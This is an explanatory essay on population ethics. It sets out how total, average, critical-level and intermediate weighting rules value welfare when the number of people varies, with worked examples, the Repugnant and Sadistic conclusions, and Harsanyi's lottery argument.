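# Fixed Total Concern in Population Ethics: How to Weight People's Welfare When Their Number Can Change

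## Persons, welfare and weights when numbers can change

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. An impartial agent gives everybody's welfare the same weight, but when the number of people can change, the agent must also decide whether that weight depends on the number. If the population doubles, each person might keep the same weight, so that the agent's total concern for people doubles. Or the total might stay fixed, so that each person's weight halves. Philosophers call the rule with a constant weight per person total utilitarianism, and the rule with a fixed total average utilitarianism. There are other rules, some of which are intermediate between these two.

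Many ordinary decisions change how many people ever live. Greaves's *Population axiology* mentions having another child, and dividing life-saving resources between the old and the young, since the young may go on to have children. For a larger historical case, *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) quotes Angus Deaton's estimate that the Chinese famine of 1958–1961 killed around 35 million people and prevented perhaps 40 million births. Economists have methods for valuing the deaths. Whether the missing births also count as a loss, and how large a loss, depends on how concern for people's welfare changes with their number.

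### Welfare and equal weights

Welfare here means how good a person's whole life is for that person, written as a number u. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that an agent who maximised average welfare at a single moment would have reason to painlessly kill anyone below the average, provided that nobody else suffered by it. Measuring welfare over whole lives removes this reason, because killing shortens a life but the victim still counts among the people who ever live. N, the number of people, therefore includes the dead and the not yet born.

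Adding up people's welfare requires a suitable scale. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) assumes a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, and assumes that these differences are comparable between people, so that a gain of two units is the same size whoever gets it. The scale also needs a zero, which Broome sets at a life without any experiences, "a life lived in a coma throughout". Broome's later book, *Weighing Lives*, instead sets zero at the level at which continuing to live would be neither better nor worse for the person. A life spent constantly at that level has zero welfare overall. Neither definition compares living with never having existed. Blackorby and colleagues reject that comparison, arguing that people who do not exist have no interests for existence to serve.

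With equal weights, swapping two people's lives leaves the value of an outcome unchanged. Equal weights also give no extra concern to the badly off. Many philosophers would add that concern, for example by transforming the welfare numbers before weighting them. Greaves leaves this out for simplicity and expects most of the discussion to apply with it included.

While the population stays the same, the size of the equal weight given to each person makes no difference to what the agent should do. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the agent can raise either one person's welfare by 10 or five people's welfare by 3 each. At a weight of 1 per person, the gains are 10 and 15. At a weight of 1/1,000, they are 0.01 and 0.015. Helping the five produces a 50% larger gain at any positive weight, because the same factor multiplies both gains. All equal-weight rules therefore favour the same option as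 long as every option contains the same number of people, the choice carries no risk, and only those people's welfare is at stake. Greaves draws the awkward consequence that accepting utilitarianism for a fixed population does not settle whether to maximise total or average welfare when numbers vary.

### One formula for the equal-weight rules

Write w(N) for the weight on each person when N people exist, and W(N) for total concern, the sum of the weights, so that W(N) = N × w(N). The value of an outcome is then

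V = w(N) × (sum of welfare) = W(N) × (average welfare).

Blackorby and colleagues call this family number-dampened utilitarianism and credit it to Yew-Kwang Ng, who set it out in 1986. Thomas Hurka had proposed the underlying idea three years earlier. In Blackorby and colleagues' version, W(N) can be any positive function of N. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021), also require that W(N) never fall as N rises. The two simplest choices are W(N) = N, which makes every weight 1 and V the sum of welfare, and W(N) = 1, which makes every weight 1/N and V the average. Multiplying W(N) by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking, so at this stage fixed totals of 1 and 1,000 give the same rule.

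The product form is not logically necessary. Kuruc and colleagues list four standard requirements: a complete and consistent ranking, indifference to who has which life, no sudden jumps, and approval of any change that is better for everyone in a population of constant size. These guarantee only that value depends on N and on average welfare, adjusted for inequality if one cares about it. Critical-level utilitarianism meets all four requirements but does not have the product form, because it subtracts a constant c, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up.

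The running example uses two imaginary worlds. World A has 1,000 people at welfare 10, and world B has 100,000 people at welfare 1.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Welfare of each | 10 | 1 |
| Constant weight: weight per person | 1 | 1 |
| Constant weight: value | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fixed total of 1: weight per person | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Fixed total of 1: value | 10 | 1 |

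Only comparisons along a row mean anything; the 10,000 and the 10 for world A are in different units. Under constant weight B is ten times as good as A, and under a fixed total A is ten times as good as B. (Push the numbers in B up and the welfare down towards zero, and constant weight leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.)

The constant-weight verdict depends heavily on where the zero lies. Suppose the zero was placed one unit too low, so that the people in B actually have lives that are neither good nor bad. After correction, A's total is 9,000 and B's is 0, which reverses the ranking. The averages become 9 and 0, and the gap between them is the same as before. In general, adding a constant k to everyone's welfare adds k × W(N) to the value of an outcome. This doesn't affect the ranking if W(N) is the same for every option, which across different population sizes is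 true only of a fixed total. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, reach the same point by starting from a planner's ranking of populations of all sizes. They prove that, under three conditions, the ranking must follow a sum of utilities whose unit of measurement can be chosen freely but whose zero cannot.

Finding the zero in practice is hard. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to measure and improve wellbeing, describes the problem on the usual 0-to-10 survey scale of life satisfaction, a measure of welfare at a time. If the neutral point is 5, extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 counts as a harm. If it is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Any point in between looks arbitrary. An agent with a fixed total can rank A against B without settling where the neutral point is.

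### Rules between the two

Let total concern for a population of N people be W(N) = N^θ, where the growth exponent θ is the percentage by which total concern rises when population rises by one per cent. Constant weight has θ = 1 and a fixed total has θ = 0. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) use this form for the intermediate rules in *Population and Welfare*, for a population of identical people. Kuruc and colleagues recommend a similar one-parameter scale to economists who want to test whether a policy verdict holds under different ethical views.

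Worlds A and B tie at θ = 1/2, each scoring about 316, because B has a hundred times as many people at a tenth of the welfare, and the square root of a hundred is ten. B scores higher than A if θ is above 1/2 and lower if θ is below it. W(N) need not be a power of N, but any smooth W(N) has a growth exponent at each population size, and that exponent may change as the population grows.

### The break-even welfare of an added person

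Comparing whole worlds hides what happens at the margin. Suppose that N people have average welfare m, and that one more person comes into existence with welfare u, without affecting anyone else. The break-even welfare is the u that leaves value unchanged:

W(N) × m = W(N + 1) × (N × m + u) / (N + 1).

Solving for u gives

u = m × [ (N + 1) × W(N) / W(N + 1) − N ].

Blackorby and colleagues derive this equation and call its solution the critical level. To avoid confusion, "critical level" will from here on mean only the constant c in critical-level utilitarianism. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome calls break-even welfare the neutral level for adding a life.

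Now put in W(N) = N^θ. The equation becomes

u = m × N × [ (1 + 1/N)^(1 − θ) − 1 ],

and for large N this is very nearly (1 − θ) × m. The approximation sets in quickly. At θ = 1/2 the exact multiple of the average is 0.41 for a population of one, 0.49 for ten, and 0.4999 for a thousand. At the two ends no approximation is needed: break-even welfare is exactly zero under constant weight and exactly the existing average under a fixed total.

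A newcomer with welfare u adds about u × w(N) to the weighted total. Unless θ = 1, the newcomer's arrival also reduces the weight on everyone else's welfare by a fraction of about (1 − θ)/N. Summed over N people with average welfare m, this reduction lowers the total by about (1 − θ) × m × w(N). The newcomer's own welfare has to make up for that loss. The existing people are no worse off, but the agent gives their welfare less weight.

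In world A, break-even welfare is 0 under constant weight, about 5 at θ = 1/2, and 10 under a fixed total. A person added at welfare 4 has a good life, well above the zero level, and constant weight counts the addition as a gain of 4. Under a fixed total, the addition makes things worse because it lowers the average from 10 to about 9.994. In world B, where the average is 1, adding the same person raises the average, so a fixed total counts it as an improvement. The zero level describes how a life goes for the person living it, while break-even welfare depends on the weighting rule and, for every θ below 1, on how well off everyone else is. If the average is negative, break-even welfare under these rules is negative too, so adding someone with a bad life can count as an improvement.

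Break-even welfare need not be a constant share of the average. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which W(N) is 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 for populations of one to four, and stays at 3 for larger ones. The break-even welfare for a person added to populations of one to four is then 0, 0.31, 0.47 and 1 times the average. This share rises as the rule moves from a constant weight per person to a fixed total.

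Broome observes that few economists have explicitly defended averaging, and he suspects that much of its appeal comes from the thought that adding people has no value in itself, because the aim is to make people well off, not to have a lot of them. But a fixed total of concern does not make adding people neutral. Adding a person at welfare 12 to world A raises the average, so it counts as an improvement even though it benefits none of the thousand people already there. An agent who is indifferent to adding people with good lives therefore needs a different rule.

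### When the choice of W(N) matters

The equal-weight rules all agreed about a fixed population because w(N) was a common factor. It is no longer one when the options contain different numbers of people, as A and B do. Adhami and colleagues use real data to show how much the choice of rule can then matter, though they measure welfare in a given year instead of over whole lives. Between 1960 and 2019 consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, while Japan's population grew by 30 per cent and Mexico's tripled. To put both kinds of growth in one unit, they multiply population growth by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and add growth in consumption per person. Across 101 countries v averages about 2.7. Growth averages 6.2 per cent a year on this total-utilitarian measure, compared with 2.1 per cent for consumption per person alone. Mexico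 rises from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd. A growth exponent of θ multiplies the population term by θ, so θ = 1/2 would give average growth of a little over 4 per cent.

The zero level matters here too. Consumption data can show how much better one standard of living is than another, but not how good either is compared with a neutral life. Adhami and colleagues estimate that from the extra pay American workers demand for riskier jobs, which implies a value of about $185,000 for a year of life in 2006, when consumption per person was $38,000. This assumes that people value existing at all in the same way as they value living longer. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a good part of the gap between 6.2 and 2.1 depends on it.

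Theories that score outcomes very differently can still give similar advice. Kuruc and colleagues find that total and average utilitarianism mostly favor the same direction on practical questions, such as whether to cut carbon emissions, even where they differ on how strongly. In standard models, a planner who puts more weight on population size chooses more people. But Lawson and Spears show in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints* that this planner may choose fewer people today if a resource can run out and the planner discounts the future only a little.

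The weights also stop being a common factor when N is uncertain, since each person's weight then varies from one possible population to another. The same happens when concern for others competes with another aim, such as the agent's own welfare. *The Value of Limited Altruism*, by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, would handle that conflict by setting lower bounds on some people's welfare. When aims compete, even the constant in front of W(N) matters. Fixed totals of 1 and 1,000 rank worlds A and B identically, but an agent with the larger total should give up much more of everything else to get A.

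## The same weight for every person, however many there are

Constant weight makes the value of an outcome the plain sum of welfare:

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N = N × (average welfare).

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated the rule in the second form in *Methods of Ethics*, saying that utilitarians should encourage population growth up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. He meant to correct political economists of Malthus's school, who often assumed that the best population was the one with the highest average happiness. He thought many utilitarians had also overlooked the difference between maximizing the total and maximizing the average.

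The two targets can be far apart. Suppose that crowding lowers welfare, so that each person in a population of N has welfare 20 − N/100. The average is highest when hardly anyone exists. The total is 7,500 for 500 people, peaks at 10,000 for 1,000 people, and falls back to 7,500 for 1,500. The peak is world A from the running example, where everyone has welfare 10. One more person there would have a welfare of about 10 but would lower the welfare of each of the other thousand by about 0.01, a combined loss of about 10. To maximize the total, growth should therefore stop at 1,000 people, even though the next person would have a good life.

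Sidgwick applied the rule to every being capable of pleasure and pain. He also gave future people full weight, because the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view".

### Ignoring the people a choice does not affect

Much of the case for constant weight is that adding a person doesn't change the weight on anyone else. We can therefore work out what a new life contributes without knowing how many other people there are or how well they live.

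Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit. A single parent has a disabled child whose life will be neutral, at welfare 0, unless the parent devotes extra resources to it. With the resources, the child's welfare is 5 and the parent's is 6. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that one, the parent's welfare is 6, the first child's is 0 and the second child's is 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so constant weight favours having the second child. Including Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare, e, is the same either way, changes the totals to 11 + e and 12 + e, and the gap is still 1. Under a fixed total, the answer would depend on Euclid's welfare.

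Separability requires that neither the welfare nor the number of people unaffected by a choice makes a difference to which option is better. To test this requirement, Blackorby and colleagues imagine colonists who settle on a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth, so that neither group can affect the other. If separability holds, the colonists can work out which of their options is best without guessing how many people live on Earth. Separability also has a practical advantage, since nobody has good data on the welfare of the long dead or of people in the far future. Blackorby and colleagues accept that someone could argue that the total number of people who ever live matters in itself, in which case the dead do count, but they find separability more attractive.

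Separability and equal weights together leave only rules that add up u − c over everybody, where u is a person's welfare and c is a constant. Suppose that adding a person at welfare c to one particular population leaves the value of the outcome unchanged. The existing people are unaffected, so under separability their number and welfare are irrelevant, and c must be the break-even welfare for every other population as well. Total utilitarianism is the rule with c = 0, and choosing zero takes a further argument.

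### The Repugnant Conclusion

If N people each have a high welfare m, a second population in which everyone has a small positive welfare ε contains more total welfare once its size passes N × m / ε. This number may be enormous, but it is finite however small ε is, so some population of barely good lives always ranks above the first.

World A has a total of 10,000. A population at welfare 1 needs just over 10,000 people to exceed that total, and world B has 100,000. At welfare 0.01, it would need just over a million. Parfit (1984) made the point on a larger scale in *Reasons and Persons*. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, though its members have lives "barely worth living". If the ten billion have welfare 100 and the larger population has welfare 0.01, the larger population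 needs a little over 100 trillion people.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) imagines a huge population, Z, whose members have lives that are barely good. These lives are drab, unlike those that are barely good because their ecstasies just outweigh their agonies. People in Z never suffer, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes". Z has the greatest sum of happiness in the way that a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each might hold the most milk.

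Nobody could choose between ten billion excellent lives and Z, because the resources to support Z do not exist. Parfit denies that this protects the total view. He contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, a being who gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. For the monster to deserve all the world's resources on utilitarian grounds, its life would have to be millions of times better than any we know, and we cannot imagine such a life. We can imagine a barely good life, and Z contains many such lives. Z is impossible only because there are too few resources, and Parfit thinks a moral principle should still give an acceptable answer about it.

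The derivation needs two assumptions, which Greaves states: that welfare has a structure like that of the real numbers, and that the range of possible outcomes is rich enough. If no quantity of slight goods could add up to one excellent life, the quotient N × m / ε would not exist.

### Why the size of the future comes to dominate

The same multiplication applies to more realistic choices. Suppose the 1,000 people in world A are the present generation, and a million people will live after them, also at welfare 10. The total is then 10,010,000, and the present generation contributes about a thousandth of it. Doubling the present generation's welfare would add 10,000. Adding 1,000 future people at welfare 10, which would make the future population 0.1% larger, would add the same amount, and so would raising each future person's welfare by 0.01. Adding slightly more than 1,000 future people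 at welfare 10 would therefore justify reducing the present generation's welfare to zero.

Each present person still counts for 1 in this calculation, but there are a thousand future people for every present one. Under separability, future people whom a choice doesn't affect cancel out of the comparison, so the future dominates only when present choices can change how many people live later or how well they live. But if there are a billion future people, a change of 0.00001 in the welfare of each matters as much as doubling the welfare of the present thousand.

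Sidgwick allowed one reason for giving posterity less attention, which is that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are more uncertain. He also assumed that human lives are good on average. If the million future people had welfare −1 instead of 10, they would still dominate the sum, but they would subtract a million from it, and the agent should want them not to exist. The agent's preferences about future people therefore depend heavily on which lives have welfare above zero.

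### What happens when the zero moves

Correcting the zero by one unit brought world B's total down to 0 and put world A ahead. If the correction lowers every welfare number by 2, B's total falls from 100,000 to −100,000, worse than an empty world, while A's falls only to 8,000. A ranks above B once the correction exceeds about 0.91.

An error of that size is easy to make. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, suggests that people trying to picture a poor life could mistake a welfare of −1 for a welfare of 2. He is defending the total view, and argues that we shouldn't trust our dislike of Z if we can't tell slightly good lives from slightly bad ones. But the same difficulty makes it hard to apply the total view to a large population whose welfare is near zero. Sidgwick's evidence that ordinary lives are good was that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils. That is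 some evidence that they value going on living, but weaker evidence about the value of their lives as a whole.

### Moving the zero on purpose

Critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson proposed in 1984, makes the same subtraction deliberately. Its formula is

V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (u_N − c) = N × (average welfare − c).

Setting a critical level uses the same arithmetic as correcting a misplaced zero, but the interpretation is different. If the agent has misjudged the zero by 2, the people in world B turn out to have bad lives. With a critical level of 2, they still have good lives at welfare 1, but the agent counts each of them as a loss of 1. Break-even welfare is the critical level c for every population, so the rule is separable.

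A positive c blocks the Repugnant Conclusion in its original form. If the people in Z have welfare below c, adding more of them makes the total more negative, so Z is always worse than a population whose average is above c. A c above 1 also reverses the verdict about the single parent. At c = 2, the values are 7 for helping the disabled child and 6 for having a second child, which agrees with what many people think about the case.

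Blackorby and colleagues report that, given a few basic conditions and no preference for inequality, any rule whose break-even welfare never rises above zero leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must therefore accept a break-even welfare that is sometimes positive, which means that adding people with good lives sometimes brings no improvement or makes things worse, even when it harms nobody.

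The table adds a world M, in which 1,000 people live in misery at welfare −10.

| | World A | World B | World M |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Welfare of each | 10 | 1 | −10 |
| Value with c = 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | −10,000 |
| Value with c = 0.5 | 9,500 | 50,000 | −10,500 |
| Value with c = 2 | 8,000 | −100,000 | −12,000 |

A critical level of 0.5 is too low to change the ranking of A and B. A critical level of 2 ranks A first, but it also makes B worse than M, even though B contains a hundred thousand people with good lives and M contains a thousand in misery. About 12,000 people at welfare 1 would be as bad as M, because each of them counts as −1 and each person in M counts as −12. With a critical level of 30, as Blackorby and colleagues point out, one life at −30 is better than four lives at 10, since −60 is greater than −80.

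Following Gustaf Arrhenius, philosophers call verdicts of this kind sadistic conclusions. In Huemer's general version for critical levels, however many people are in torment, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be worse. He finds this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. It does seem worse in one respect, because it ranks good lives below terrible ones, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion ranks many slightly good lives above fewer excellent ones.

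Greaves notes that a critical-level rule still implies a weaker repugnant conclusion, about lives just above c. At c = 2, for instance, a world of just over 80,000 people at welfare 2.1 is better than world A. This may be acceptable if c is high enough that a life just above it is plainly good. But raising c also means that a wider range of good lives counts as a loss, and that each counts as a larger loss.

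Blackorby and colleagues prove that any separable rule meeting their basic conditions leads to the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion, unless it sometimes counts adding people with bad lives as an improvement. They also construct a hybrid rule that avoids both conclusions but is not separable. It ranks worlds by the critical-level sum when average welfare is above c, by average welfare when it is between zero and c, and by the plain sum when average welfare is zero or below. Every world in a higher band ranks above every world in a lower one. In the single-parent case with c = 2, the hybrid ranks helping the disabled child higher if Euclid's welfare was 10, and having a second child higher if it was −14. Blackorby and colleagues themselves keep separability and defend a positive critical level, accepting the sadistic conclusion.

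### Arguments for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The other option is to keep c at zero and accept that Z is better. Huemer argues for this in two steps. Start with a million people at welfare 100, a total of 100 million. Now suppose that each of them has 101 instead, and that 99 million other people exist with welfare 1, which brings the total to 200 million. Huemer counts this as an improvement, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. Next, suppose that all 100 million have welfare 3. This is also an improvement, since the total rises to 300 million, the average is higher and welfare is equal. If "better than" is transitive, a hundred million people at welfare 3 are better than a million at welfare 100.

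To resist the argument, one has to reject either one of its steps or transitivity. The first step fails under a critical-level rule with c = 10, which gives the three worlds values of 90 million, −800 million and −700 million. Huemer thinks rejecting this step is indefensible, because everybody who would exist in either world would have a self-interested reason to prefer the second. Blackorby and colleagues could answer that the extra 99 million have no such reason, since nobody is better off for having come into existence. But a defender of the critical level still has to say that the change makes the world worse even though the original million gain and nobody is worse off.

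Parfit found a version of this first step hard to reject, though he wanted to avoid the conclusion. He imagined a past century in which nobody had crossed the Atlantic and people in the Americas had good lives but were worse off than people elsewhere. He thought most of us could not honestly say it would have been better if the Americas had been empty.

If the argument is sound, something must explain why the conclusion seems so wrong. Huemer suggests that people picture themselves living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happy, which ignores how many people each world contains. He also thinks we are bad at adding up small amounts. In one study he cites, people were more willing to wear seat belts when told the lifetime risk of injury instead of the risk per trip. Large numbers also feel much alike, so a billion lives move us hardly more than a million.

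Parfit (2016) replied to the last of these points that people may be unable to imagine billions of lives, but they can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. This shows that the belief is intelligible, but Huemer asked whether we hold it for a good reason, and a habit of ignoring large numbers could produce this belief.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also has a theoretical advantage. Since Parfit's book, several authors have proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a particular set of attractive conditions. According to Greaves, one condition in each theorem requires rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Total utilitarianism meets all the others, so someone who accepts the conclusion avoids the conflict in every theorem.

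In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers, economists and researchers, including Greaves, Broome and Ng, published a joint statement titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other properties of the theory may prove decisive. They add that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt ethics as a whole. They neither endorse nor reject total utilitarianism, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

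Their reasons differ, and some reject arguments that others give. Some think the intuition against Z is unreliable, or that the impossibility theorems are good arguments for the conclusion. Others observe that theories which disagree about Z may agree about every choice anyone will actually face. A further argument is that the conclusion may be ill-defined, because it relies on the idea of a life barely worth living, and perhaps nobody can say which lives those are before deciding which additions make a population better. If so, the problem of locating zero undermines both total utilitarianism's verdicts and the objection to it.

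The signatures don't show that the statement is right, and the debate has continued. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, still describe the conclusion as apparently unacceptable and as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters. Parfit, however, had moved some way towards the signatories' view. Zuber and colleagues quote a 2017 article in which he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because the implausibility of a conclusion is not enough to justify rejecting strong arguments for it. They doubt that he would have agreed with all their claims. They also give an example of how someone might choose a theory without using the Repugnant Conclusion as a test. A person could adopt a critical level because separability seems right and because adding people with barely good lives doesn't seem to be an improvement in the limited populations that policies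 really affect.

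## A fixed total shared equally

With a fixed total of 1, each of N people has a weight of 1/N, and the value of an outcome is average welfare. A world where everyone has welfare 1 is then worse than a world where everyone has welfare 10, however many people the first contains, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) reports that almost no one accepts the rule, and tries to improve on it. Grill thinks its appeal comes from what we can infer from an average. If a population's average welfare is very high, many of its members have very good lives, but its total welfare can be enormous just because it has a lot of members.

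When a newcomer joins N people, each existing person's weight falls from 1/N to 1/(N + 1), a loss of 1/(N × (N + 1)). Over all N people these losses add up to 1/(N + 1), which is exactly the newcomer's weight. In world A, with its 1,000 people at welfare 10, each person gives up about a millionth and the newcomer receives about a thousandth. The value of the outcome changes by

(u − m) / (N + 1),

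where u is the newcomer's welfare and m is the existing average. This accounts for the newcomer at welfare 4 who lowered world A's average to about 9.994: the newcomer contributes 4/1,001, and the others' smaller weights cost 10/1,001.

Sharing the total equally also makes a benefit to one person count for less as the population grows. Raising one person's welfare by 10 adds 0.01 to the average of 1,000 people but 0.005 to the average of 2,000. Grill finds this implausible for people alive now, because helping someone should not become half as valuable if we discover that the present population is twice as large as we thought. Grill can accept it for people not yet born, such as the beneficiary of a trust fund who will be born in 2207. Discovering that the present population is larger would not change the priorities among present people, so it would make a practical difference only when helping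 them competes with something outside the average.

### Good lives, bad lives and the zero level

Under a fixed total, moving the zero level doesn't change any ranking, which is useful when we don't know where that level is. But it also means that the distinction between good and bad lives doesn't affect the ranking.

Averaging ranks a thousand people at welfare 101 above one person at welfare 100, and hardly anyone would object. But subtracting 200 from every number doesn't change the ranking, so an averager must also rank a thousand people at −99 above one person at −100, which is much harder to believe. Similarly, most people would agree that one person at −99 is better than a thousand at −100. But if we add 200 to every number, an averager must also accept that one person at 101 is better than a thousand at 100, which is again harder to believe.

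The location of the zero level affects average utilitarianism's rankings only when one of the worlds is empty. A reader of a blog post by the economist John Quiggin asked how the theory scores a world with no people. The formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so an averager who wants to compare an empty world with a populated one must assign the empty world a number. If that number is 0, world B, at welfare 1, is better than an empty world. But if the zero level turns out to be two units higher, B's welfare is -1 and B is worse than an empty world.

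### Harsanyi's lottery

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Imagine a self-interested person choosing between societies without knowing which position they will occupy, but with an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of N people, each position has a probability of 1/N, so the chooser's expected welfare is

(1/N) × u₁ + (1/N) × u₂ + … + (1/N) × u_N,

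which is the average. The weights sum to one because the probabilities do, and the probabilities do because the chooser will live exactly one of these lives. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, quotes Harsanyi's statement of 1975 that the model "yields a moral theory based on the principle of average utility".

An online essay, *Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, applies the lottery to populations of different sizes. One world has a million people with an average welfare of 10, and the other has 100 people with an average of 11. Someone who will become a random citizen of whichever world they choose should pick the smaller one. They should still pick it if it had only one citizen, leaving aside the value of company.

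Philosophers have argued mostly about how the chooser should treat risk. John Rawls placed people behind a similar "veil of ignorance", but thought they should judge a society by its worst position. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that people who thought they were equally likely to be anyone would do best, in expectation, by choosing the average principle, and that much of the debate is about whether Rawls can rule out those probabilities. Chung describes a proposal by Lara Buchak, in which a risk-averse chooser gives extra weight to the worse positions without ignoring the better ones.

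These disagreements don't affect the size of total concern. Rawls's chooser puts a weight of 1 on the worst position and 0 on the rest. Buchak's chooser spreads the weight unequally, but it still adds up to 1. Anyone who evaluates a society as a gamble over a single life has a fixed total, whatever their attitude to risk.

Goetz (2009), in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, tried to derive averaging without a veil of ignorance. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between giving two equally likely future selves 5 each and giving one of them 10 and the other 0. Goetz argued that anyone who accepts this for future selves should also accept it for different people, and so should maximise the average. Wei Dai replied that this requires a social version of the independence axiom, which says that if A is better than B, then A with some further group added must be better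 than B with the same group added.

When A and B differ in size, averaging violates that version of the axiom. One person at 10 has a higher average than 1,000 people at 9, but adding 1,000 people at 0 to each changes the averages to about 0.01 and 4.5, which reverses the ranking. The original axiom mixes lotteries in fixed proportions, so Goetz's analogy holds only if the proportions of people at each level matter and their number does not. An argument for averaging has to show that this is true. Goetz accepted during the discussion that the theorem does not settle comparisons between populations of different sizes.

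### A chooser who might not exist

Harsanyi's chooser is certain to exist in whichever society they pick. Suppose instead that there is a fixed pool of M possible people, that N of them exist in a given outcome, and that the chooser is equally likely to be any of the M. If not existing counts as 0, the chooser's expected welfare is

(N/M) × (average welfare) + (1 − N/M) × 0 = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / M.

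Each existing person now has a weight of 1/M, and M is the same for every outcome, so the chooser ranks outcomes by total welfare. Suppose M, the size of the pool, is ten million. The world with a million people at 10 gives the chooser a one-in-ten chance of welfare 10, for an expected welfare of 1. The world with 100 people at 11 gives a one-in-100,000 chance of welfare 11, for an expected welfare of 0.00011. A self-interested chooser now picks the larger world, where expected welfare is about 9,000 times higher.

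The chooser does not have to value non-existence at 0. If they value it at c, their expected welfare is

c + (1/M) × [(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (u_N − c)],

and they rank outcomes exactly as critical-level utilitarianism does. The lottery can therefore support averaging, the plain total or a critical level, depending on what we tell the chooser about their chance of existing and how they value not existing.

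Chung observes in a footnote that Harsanyi's argument supports total utilitarianism as well as it supports average utilitarianism if the population is fixed, since the two rules then agree. Leong (2015), in *Population ethics: In favour of total utilitarianism over average*, describes the gap in the argument another way. Each outcome has both an expected welfare and a number of people who receive it, and ranking these pairs requires a further principle. Reducing the outcome to a single lottery discards the number without justification.

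A defender of Harsanyi can object to the pool of possible people on two grounds, which Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) set out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*. First, the veil is supposed to identify principles that people would choose for themselves, but people who never exist will not live under any principles. Second, a possible person would have to compare existing with never existing, and it is far from clear that this comparison makes sense. Blackorby and colleagues reject it. These are good reasons not to treat the calculation with M as a proof of total utilitarianism, but they don't repair the original argument. A chooser who is certain to exist has no personal stake in how many other people exist, so their indifference to the number is little evidence about whether the number matters.

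Restricting the veil to actual people also has difficulties. Gustafsson and Mogensen imagine a first generation that can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation lives much better. The people behind the veil reason that the second generation's existence depends on their decision but their own cannot. They conclude that they are the first generation and, out of self-interest, save nothing.

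To block this reasoning, Gustafsson and Mogensen suppose that the parties treat their choice as evidence of which principles their society follows, rather than as a cause of it. Choosing a principle of saving is then good news for a party, because it leaves open that they belong to the richer second generation. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that parties who reason like this would choose to maximise the expected average. This is a much more careful version of the lottery argument, but it requires a contractualist theory of justice and an evidential theory of rational choice. They point out that parties who cared only about the causal effects of their choice would have no preference between principles in this set-up.

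### Quiggin and the members of the group

In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, John Quiggin (2023) argues for averaging from the premise that only a group's members can have a claim on it. He treats utilitarianism as a theory for families and political communities dividing resources among their members. Suppose a family is deciding whether to have another child. If the child is born, its welfare gets the same weight as everyone else's. If not, the existing members have equal weights, and Quiggin thinks it makes no sense to reserve extra weight for a child who doesn't exist. If everyone in the smaller family would be better off than everyone in the larger one, the family should stay small. Quiggin concludes that we should want a social order with the highest average utility.

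According to *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick* (Quiggin 2026), the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, favoured limiting population, and Francis Place took legal risks to publish information about contraception in the 1820s. On Quiggin's reading, they cared about existing people and the children who would actually be born, but not about hypothetical extra people who might increase the total. Quiggin says Sidgwick then made total welfare the standard without much argument.

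The history is weak evidence for averaging. The early utilitarians accepted Malthus's claim that unlimited population growth would reduce most people to subsistence, and someone who maximises total welfare can also oppose growth if crowding does enough harm. A reader of the 2026 post quoted J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian, making much the same point about birth control.

A larger problem with the argument about weight is that total utilitarians don't give absent children any weight either. Suppose each member of a family of four has welfare 10, but all five would have welfare 9 if there were a fifth member. The totals are 40 and 45, and the 40 includes no term for the absent fifth person. The two rules differ in whether each of the four has the same weight in both cases, or a quarter in one and a fifth in the other. Giving equal weight to everyone who exists is compatible with both rules.

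Quiggin also judges that the family should stay small if everyone would then be better off. This is plausible for a family, and it does count against the total. But it does not cover cases in which the existing members lose nothing. If the four stay at 10 and the fifth would have welfare 8, the average falls from 10 to 9.6, so averaging opposes a birth that leaves the existing members no worse off and gives the child a good life.

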